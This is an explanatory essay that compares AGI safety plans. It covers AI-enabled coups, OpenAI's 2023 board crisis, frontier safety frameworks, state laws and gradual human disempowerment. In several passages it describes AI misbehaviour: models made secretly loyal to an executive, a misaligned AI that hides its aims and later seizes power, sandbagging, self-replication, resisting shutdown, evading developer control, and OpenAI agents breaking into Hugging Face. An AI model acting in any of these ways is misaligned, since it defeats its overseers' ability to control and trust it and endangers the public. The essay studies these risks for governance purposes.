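Telling AI to obey the law could also entrench bad governments. Filan points out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law. If every soldier and official were a law-abiding AI, a breakaway like that might become impossible, even from a terrible government. Davidson agrees that this could lock in too much, and suggests that AI might instead predict how reasonable judges would rule in good faith.

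A company can also drop any measure that it adopted alone. The coup report accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but gives reasons to expect them to help anyway. A government can't rewrite its supplier's terms of service by itself, and people who benefit from openness will resist losing it. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance. Finally, nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to make seizing it difficult. The point about opportunists seems the strongest for companies, because a rule that only makes a plot slow and awkward would be enough to stop an opportunist.

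### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known test of an internal check on power at an AI developer took place at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. This arrangement was meant to put the mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

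Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he was one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and only one of those four, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

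Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that trust had broken down and that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that the decision to remove him hadn't come from worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances. Altman said he should have handled his dispute with a former director with more grace. He later called the affair a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

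Later reporting made the directors' decision look less impulsive. In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described how Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had collected evidence against Altman. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the directors a memo of about 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But he said that much of his material came from Murati and that he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. The directors had more reason to act than they told the public, but their evidence was too weak to justify such a drastic step.

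The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but he was reinstated. The dispute was about his honesty, and nobody accused him of plotting to take over a country. Employees might well side with a board that caught its chief executive doing that. They also had a financial interest in his return, since many were about to sell shares at a very high valuation. Still, a board that can't dismiss a popular chief executive over candour is weak protection against one who is hiding something worse.

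Davidson and his co-authors also think it matters who decided the outcome. Hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to stop working, and the company couldn't function without them. If AI did their work, a board or a chief executive could ignore such a letter. Whoever controlled the AI when the dispute began would probably win.

### A committee in charge

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do its own research, and the AI turns out to be misaligned. In the worse of two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills everyone. In the better one, OpenBrain slows down, the government merges its rivals into it, and researchers align a superintelligence.

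An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, then controls the AI. The whole committee has to approve any change to the AI's rules. Every member can read the records of everyone else's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others.

These rules work quite well in the story. When an election approaches, the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee gives both major parties the same access, partly from idealism and partly because members fear that someone would expose them if they didn't. But the rules mostly protect the members from one another. The committee discusses whether it needs safeguards against its own desire for power, but mostly avoids the question.

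The scenario openly labels the outcome a "Committee Takeover" on its timeline and describes the committee as "thankfully" using its power in a way that is largely good for the world. At most twenty people decide humanity's future, and things go well because they happen to behave decently. In the story, none of them seized power alone earlier because some had scruples and others feared that their allies or the AI would betray them. The researchers had also made the AI's reasoning readable, which would have made a secret loyalty easier to detect.

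### How the risk compares with AI takeover

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover, but he thinks an additional person could do more good working to prevent coups because so few people do. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also notes that very few people work on reducing the risk of such concentration.

He thinks this risk is important mainly because of people's motives. Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody with a plague, and most powerful people would help stop anyone who did. But many people want more power, and by default some of them will control extremely capable AI. They could also keep the power they took for a very long time, whereas a biological attack would probably leave survivors who could recover. He says he hasn't thought about the comparison with terrorism in depth.

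When pressed for a number, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly his figure for AI takeover, and called it "very made up". He thinks a few companies will probably develop superintelligence and their leaders will probably want somewhat more power. He is much less sure that an executive would take a really egregious step, such as ordering that an AI be made secretly loyal to them, or that the plot would then work. He suggested about 40% for each of these two steps. Multiplying them gives 16%, and the uncertainty in the earlier steps lowers that further. While explaining this, he began to wonder whether the figure should be higher, since either a president or a company could carry out a coup. His estimate is too uncertain to show whether a coup is as likely as an AI takeover, but it is high enough that ignoring coups looks like a mistake.

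The claim that this risk is neglected has become outdated faster. In 2025 most of the best-known plans said little about AI companies' own leaders. By 2026 Amodei had listed AI companies among the possible threats, Claude's constitution prohibited help with seizing power, and *AI 2040* warned of concentrated power. More people now mention the risk, but mentioning it takes much less work than building an audit that could catch a chief executive trying to seize power.

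The two risks also share many remedies. Audits, monitoring of computing power and protection for whistleblowers would help expose a scheming AI or a scheming executive. Davidson sees one serious conflict, over whether a government should merge all AI development into a single project. A merger might end the race between companies and make the model harder to steal, but it would also put the strongest AI under one set of leaders, with no comparable developer left to check them.

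### Would rivals and governments resist?

The most natural objection is that somebody would stop the plotters, since an AI company has competitors with AI of their own and a state has an army. In *AI 2027*, one company, OpenBrain, dominates, which makes a plot easier. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has stronger competition. It starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind it.

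Davidson agrees that rivals help, and thinks even two independent companies would provide much of the protection. They could examine each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and the other's switch the robot off. But this only works if the army buys from both companies and neither gets far ahead. In *AI 2027*, the AI eventually makes a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a one-month lead would equal about four years of ordinary progress.

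Davidson thinks a plotter might need only 10% of military AI to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Governments are a real obstacle to a company trying to seize power, but not to their own leaders. Davidson is especially worried about China and Russia, where the rulers have already removed most of the checks on their power.

### Is existing law enough?

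Coups are already illegal, so a new law against them would add little, but the steps that lead up to one may be legal. *AI 2027* suggests that if a company's AI has to follow the chief executive's orders, an order to make the next AI secretly obedient to him would "probably not even be illegal". Davidson likewise thinks a president could legally have military robots that simply follow his commands, although he thinks this would go against the intention of the Constitution, whose framers didn't plan for an army that can't refuse orders.

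Regulators may have more power over internal deployment than they use. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public release. A court might therefore apply some of these laws to a model used only inside the company, but someone would first have to find out about the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that, in current practice, most obligations begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. An executive could have had years to use the system by then.

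Laws also need people to enforce them. A court ruling against a ruler has an effect because officials and soldiers obey the court, and the coup report predicts that AI will replace those people. A law would help most if it gave outsiders access early, while developers still needed their staff.

### What if the AI is misaligned?

Filan raised a subtler objection, which he jokingly called his "hopium". A company that builds a secretly loyal AI has proved that an AI can hide its real loyalty, so its leaders should worry that the AI is hiding something from them too. If they use it to take over, they may end up handing the country to the AI.

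Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company would have trained the AI to pass particular tests, including those that outside auditors use. Passing them doesn't show that the AI could pass a test it had never seen, and the company could keep some secret tests for itself. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible earlier than spontaneous scheming, because a company could set a million AI researchers to work on planting a loyalty, while an AI that schemes on its own has to work everything out by itself.

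Filan replied that executives have comfortable lives, and that even a 5% chance of helping a hostile AI to power should deter them. Davidson answered that a company that has released the model has already accepted this risk. But he conceded, as a point he hadn't considered before, that a plotter would have to push the AI into the army faster than competitors could push in theirs, and that an executive who feared misalignment would be reluctant to do that.

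This objection is a reason to think a coup is less likely to succeed, but not that an attempt would be much less dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that few people would use an AI that was obviously misaligned. If the AI hid its aims, the plotters might win and rule for a while before it took power for itself. That risk gives executives a selfish reason not to attempt a coup, but only if they take misalignment seriously. Those who dismiss it are also the most likely to trust a misaligned AI.

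## Which risks come with thresholds or legal duties

A company that mentions a risk in an essay doesn't have to do anything about it. A capability threshold commits the company to more, but the company sets the threshold and can rewrite it, so only a law binds the company if it changes its mind.

By December 2026 the main developers had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and a California law covered some of the same risks. No major developer had a threshold for job loss, unequal benefits or a chief executive who misuses the company's AI.

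### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

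OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can run the whole laboratory process without a person. For a High model, OpenAI must tighten security and add safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must stop development until it has worked out safeguards strong enough for that level.

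OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds measure the speed of research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. One sign that a model has reached Critical is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

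OpenAI's staff run the tests and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, make the final decision, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the thresholds restrain product managers and researchers much more than they restrain the chief executive.

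OpenAI has no separate threshold for misaligned AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. When a model reaches the High level in that category, OpenAI must have these safeguards in place before using the model widely inside the company. The link makes sense because a model that is good at hacking could disable the monitoring that protects against other risks. But a misaligned model could also do harm without hacking, for example by giving researchers bad advice.

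OpenAI also studies five "research categories" that don't have full thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, and the others are things a model might do: act for long periods without human direction, deliberately do badly on tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, or undermine safeguards. A few of these already have consequences. For example, if a model is High in any tracked category and OpenAI finds that it can undermine safeguards, the company has to show that its safeguards would still work.

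### The categories at five companies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also has thresholds. The table lists the categories in each company's policy.

| Company and version | Categories with thresholds | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Yes, including major new agents that only staff use |
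| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; on an exploratory basis, reasoning that could help an AI evade control | Yes, for large internal deployments of AI that does AI research |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate levels for known and new ones; sabotage by an AI that people rely on heavily; automated research | Yes, since the sabotage threshold concerns AI with wide access to sensitive systems |

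Meta's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, since 2026, loss of control. xAI's covers loss of control and malicious use of AI for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight, including Meta's but not xAI's.

METR also counted Anthropic among the eight, but TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new policy dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the change won't meaningfully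 increase the overall risk.

Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold for concentrated power. Its concerns about automated research include progress fast enough to upset the global balance of power. But that is mainly about states overtaking one another, and the threshold for automated research measures what the AI can do, regardless of who gives it orders.

### What the companies added and dropped

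OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI changed it for the first time in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It split autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication. Of these, it set thresholds only for self-improvement, because this could cause a rapid acceleration that is hard to track. The other two became research categories because OpenAI thought its account of how they would cause harm wasn't mature enough.

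OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and classified knowledge, and OpenAI can't study the danger fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI expects nuclear harm to be much more severe than radiological harm, so the move doesn't mean it considers the risk small.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

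Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the threshold built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

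Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about whether manipulation can become severe enough to warrant a threshold and whether anyone can measure it. Google DeepMind's threshold has a practical advantage because it obliges staff to check each new model, while a ban on political campaigning stays the same however persuasive the next model is. OpenAI could reply that manipulation happens through many small conversations, so no single test result would show when it had become catastrophic.

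Google DeepMind has also given more attention to misalignment over time. Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims. The September 2025 version extended the safeguards to large internal deployments of AI that can do advanced AI research, because these can be dangerous even without public access.

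Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels", under which staff must assess a risk once it becomes significant but before it is critical. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to include more protection against insiders, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Why the lists are short

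OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests, which it says it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can describe how the AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Staff can test for abilities that closely track the danger.
3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the level of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **New.** Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
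5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

There are good reasons for these tests. A threshold that staff can't measure will either never trigger or trigger whenever someone is worried, and a company that tracks every possible harm will have less time for the worst ones. But the tests favour sudden disasters with a clear cause, and several of the risks that worry people outside the companies don't fit that description.

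Job loss would probably pass the first and third tests, since mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It fails the fifth, because people lose jobs over months or years and governments can compensate them. It is only partly measurable, because a company can test whether a model does an accountant's work but not how many accountants employers will dismiss.

Thresholds for unequal benefits are even harder to set, because how benefits are shared depends on prices, taxes and ownership more than on what the model can do. But OpenAI has proposed cash payments that expand once disruption passes a set level, which implies that a threshold for disruption can work if a government runs it.

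Misuse by a company's own leaders fits the tests much better. Davidson and his co-authors have described how it could happen. It could be severe, and a ruler who no longer needs soldiers would be new and hard to remove. The risk is hard to measure because nobody can test a chief executive's intentions, but staff could test models for abilities that a plot would need, such as planting a hidden loyalty in a successor model without the company's auditors noticing.

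OpenAI mentions internal adversaries. Its security rules limit who can access a model, require logs, and call for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. But the company's leaders make the final decisions under the framework, so someone else would have to apply any threshold for misuse by leaders.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI changed its practices considerably after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra. It paused some of the work on Astra and some other training. It also introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin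 (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It said that the attack wasn't the only reason, and that its models were reaching thresholds it had largely drafted in 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

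On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold led OpenAI to pause work and require stronger safeguards, but the 2025 framework didn't specify what those safeguards were. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it when Astra did.

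The rewrite seems likely to cover training as well as release. At the end of September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to document its safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run (training by reward). Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify it. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was describing separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

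These changes mostly concern when and how closely OpenAI checks a model. They don't add economic harm or misuse by leaders to the list. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would add a different kind of threshold, based on a model's overall capability. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they leave open how anyone would enforce it and what part governments would play.

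### What the law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
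- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal threshold for harm is far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 100 people could count as a catastrophe in California and still fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. OpenAI addresses the difference in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May to show how its practices match the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). According to that framework, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

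SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks, including risks from their internal use of a model, and to regularly send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state. Duties usually begin when a company releases a model, so SB 53 is an exception. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

The definition wouldn't cover an executive who used AI to take power unless he used it to make a weapon on the list. He would be giving the orders, so the AI wouldn't be acting without human oversight and wouldn't have escaped its developer's control.

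New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow California's definition closely, but developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more risks. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last covers persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its own framework, although it has signed the code. Companies that sign must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks. The code's examples include threats to economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power.

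That is the closest these rules come to the concerns in *AI-enabled coups*, but it only requires the company to consider a risk, and the company decides whether the risk applies.

| Rule | Risks it names | Is it binding? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation; others for the company to consider | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law | Partly; the duties attach to models on the European market, including their development |
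| California, SB 53 | Weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | From January 2027 | Yes |
| White House accord | No list of risks comparable to the others | No | In practice, at OpenAI |

A state can also act without a list of risks, by using general laws that apply to any company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack happened during testing, so OpenAI may have to answer in court for a system it hadn't released.

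Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge every major AI company has identified.

The case also shows why a duty to disclose matters. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta complains OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. But if an attorney general with subpoenas struggles to find out what happened inside a company, a member of the public has very little chance of doing so.

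### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

It deals with how a company checks itself, so in principle it could apply to any risk. Its effect depends on what the auditors examine. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have begun work inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that their assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments start with models in training and internal use.

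Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

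Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. These tests address misalignment, but they may not cover a model that a chief executive had ordered to serve him secretly, because that model could be doing what its developer intended. Apollo might still find evidence of this in the training data, but its task doesn't require it to look.

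## What each kind of plan leaves out

Like Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, most plans for AGI leave some risks out.

The table rates six plans on the five risks set out at the start. "Action" means the plan makes clear who should do what. The other marks mean the authors only mention the risk, assign it to someone else, assume it away or omit it.

| Plan | Misuse | Misalignment | Societal disruption | Power concentration | Unequal sharing of benefits |
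|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, statements of 2025 and 2026 | Action | Action | Assigned | Action | Assigned |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper | Action | Action | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Bowman's checklist | Action | Action | Assigned | Assumed away | Omitted |
| Hobbhahn, *What’s the short timeline plan?* | Action, mainly against theft | Action | Omitted | Assumed away | Omitted |
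| *AI-enabled coups* | Action, for coups only | Assumed away | Omitted | Action | Omitted |
| *AI 2040* (Plan A) | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action |

Some of these marks are open to dispute. For example, OpenAI gets "action" on power concentration because it promises access for everyone, but a reader who thinks access does little to restrain the company providing it would change the mark to "mentioned".

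Bowman's row has "assumed away" because he hopes that legitimate governments will have taken over the biggest decisions by the time AI is broadly superhuman. But his checklist is one employee's, and Anthropic has since prohibited Claude from helping anyone seize power, so a row for the whole company would have "action" there.

*AI-enabled coups* also gets a low mark for misalignment, even though Davidson considers AI takeover the more important risk. The scale measures what a plan does about a risk, and most of the report's scenarios require an AI that follows instructions.

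Only *AI 2040* proposes its own measures to address lost jobs or unequal gains, and it relies on two rival governments to carry them out.

### Who restrains the developer

Altman hasn't specified the democratic decisions he promised, but Pachocki was more specific about outside control in a September 2026 essay. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but can't manage the risk alone and needs outside enforcement of formal safety standards. Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* reports that Pachocki wants laws or international agreements to set these standards. Independent auditors or government agencies could check that a company met them before it scaled up further or released an advanced model.

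That would be a real restraint, but mostly on unsafe models. An auditor could approve a model as secure, honest and easy to monitor without asking what the chief executive planned to do with it. Gândul also reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with Pachocki about the dangers but criticised OpenAI's lack of transparency. Calvin said people may take the company's warnings for self-interested hype unless it explains its specific reasons for caution.

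Bowman's checklist relies partly on Anthropic's board. In a reply, Greenblatt doubted that the board would be an independent check. He expected Anthropic's leaders to persuade the directors to defer to experts who agreed with the leaders, unless most directors had well-developed views of their own on AI safety. He thought some employees might be a better check, but that check would disappear if the company replaced its staff with AI.

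Developers also haven't said how much societal disruption would make them act. In 2023, OpenAI promised to change its release plans if they disrupted the economy, but it didn't say how much disruption would count. Its safety framework wouldn't require it to act even if one of its models put a tenth of the workforce out of work.

A company could in principle set a trigger, such as promising to slow its releases if workers' share of US GDP dropped below 50%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this share has been around 60% for over a century, which makes a sharp fall easy to notice. But no single company would know how much of the fall it had caused, and its rivals could keep releasing. This is a good reason for governments to set the trigger, though developers could still say what they would do if the share fell that far.

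### What happens after alignment

The misalignment checklists focus mostly on making AI obey, and much less on whom it should obey. In Hobbhahn's plan, it should obey the company that built it. He expects one AGI project or a few, almost certainly in the United States, protected by the government and the military. But his plan gives the government no part in deciding what the AI is for.

Hobbhahn's forecast also extends past his plan, which ends in about 2028. He expects that by 2029 AI will be able to do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, and that by 2030 billions of AI systems with superhuman abilities will be working throughout society, including in politics and the military. If he is right, most of the job losses, and many of the best opportunities to seize power, will come after his plan ends.

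Bowman uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that developers can confidently steer their AI systems. One commenter asked why anyone should expect developers, or the governments that can coerce them, to steer in a good direction, since power might corrupt them and clever arguments might mislead them. Another said that getting AI to follow instructions matters only as part of a plan to get AI to do good things. Bowman's checklist includes a placeholder for a future argument that the AI follows instructions, and this commenter wanted at least a similar placeholder for the larger goal.

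Greenblatt's main complaint was about the checklist's exit state, the situation a plan aims to end in. He wanted a clear description of it and an argument that it is acceptable, so that readers could ask whether they would want to end up there and whether the earlier steps would get them there. He thought this especially important because governments may have no plan of their own. Officials who suddenly need one will probably ask the people writing plans now.

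As far as Greenblatt could tell, Bowman's plan ends with the company solving alignment perfectly and then handing control to the government. Greenblatt objected that Bowman lists no specific research projects that could produce a perfect solution, and he suspects that few plausible ones exist and that all of them will probably fail. He also fears that once the government is in charge, the default will be to build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible, which he considers extremely dangerous, and not only because of misalignment.

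The coup report suggests a further objection to Bowman's proposal to pass these decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy. A government can have that legitimacy at the handover and lose it later, if its obedient AI makes it impossible to remove its leaders.

Greenblatt's preferred exit state is AI that can replace the best human experts and is trustworthy enough to defer to, even on important questions where people can't check its answers. He would like this AI to be no smarter than those experts, and preferably less smart, making up the difference with speed and broad knowledge. People would then have more than three years before they needed to build anything substantially smarter, and the AI would use that time to work out what to do next. Before then, companies could use AI labour to make international agreements easier to keep, for example by improving satellite tracking of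 data centres.

This is more specific than Bowman's ending, and it avoids the rush to superintelligence. But it takes far longer than the few months Greenblatt later estimated a company could secure alone, so at least one government, and probably several, would have to step in. It also ends with people deferring to AI on the most important questions, which some researchers consider a loss of control even if the AI is trustworthy.

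### Questions for an "outside consensus"

The commenter who worried about who would steer also thought that Bowman leaves deep philosophical questions to an unspecified "outside consensus" or to "institutions or processes". They said Bowman does not consider whether these would be up to the task, or how developers could help, for example by making AI better at philosophy.

These questions would soon have practical consequences if a company could run a million copies of an AI that may be conscious. Somebody would have to decide whether deleting them is wrong, whether they may own property, and whether each copy counts separately. If each copy had a vote, the company could win elections by running more copies.

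Bowman has good reason to leave such decisions to others, since few people would want an AI company to settle them for everyone. But a consensus can take generations to form, and a company already running the copies can't wait for one, so its engineers and lawyers would decide by default. Greenblatt's exit state doesn't avoid the problem either. It requires AI that is philosophically competent and really tries to answer questions whose answers people find nearly impossible to check, and nobody knows how to test for that.

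### When the plan needs the AI to obey

In their research on power concentration, Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with AI that works for the wrong person, so their recommendations tend to assume that training succeeds. If a company trains its AI to obey the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties, the protection depends on how well that training works. A misaligned AI that isn't loyal to anyone might pass every test for secret loyalties.

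Some of the coup report's measures, such as digital fingerprints and several suppliers of military AI, would help whether or not the models were aligned. But a government that followed only this report could still end up with AI systems that nobody can control, even if authority over them were well divided.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that does not fit any one column of the table. In their scenario, nobody seizes power, and every AI may do what its owner asks, but people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

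They argue that people steer society in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other comes from economies and governments needing people's work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money because somebody needs your work too. So businesses mostly make what people want, even though nobody designed the economy to do that.

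If AI does the work more cheaply, this connection weakens. Money no longer flows mainly to workers, so businesses have less reason to serve them. A state that taxes AI profits instead of citizens' wages has less reason to listen to citizens, as is the case in oil-rich states today. Competition also pushes companies to drop human oversight, as Mowshowitz warned. Young people have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the shift before AI can do the jobs.

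The process might look like success at first. In the milder version, people could be rich and have low crime and efficient public services, but have less and less say over anything. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to plans in which a government replaces lost wages with a regular payment. Citizens would have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on them, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. OpenAI's wealth fund and the dividend in *AI 2040* both have this weakness, although payments are much better than nothing. The payments would be safer if citizens directly owned the assets behind them and no government could easily take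 those assets away.

Individual developers can't do much about the problem by testing models, because the harm comes from how society uses many AI systems, and most of the prevention would have to happen there. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get around it. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

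The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice and fight back. Beliefs about the future also change it. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Likewise, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise, vote and protest well before it can.

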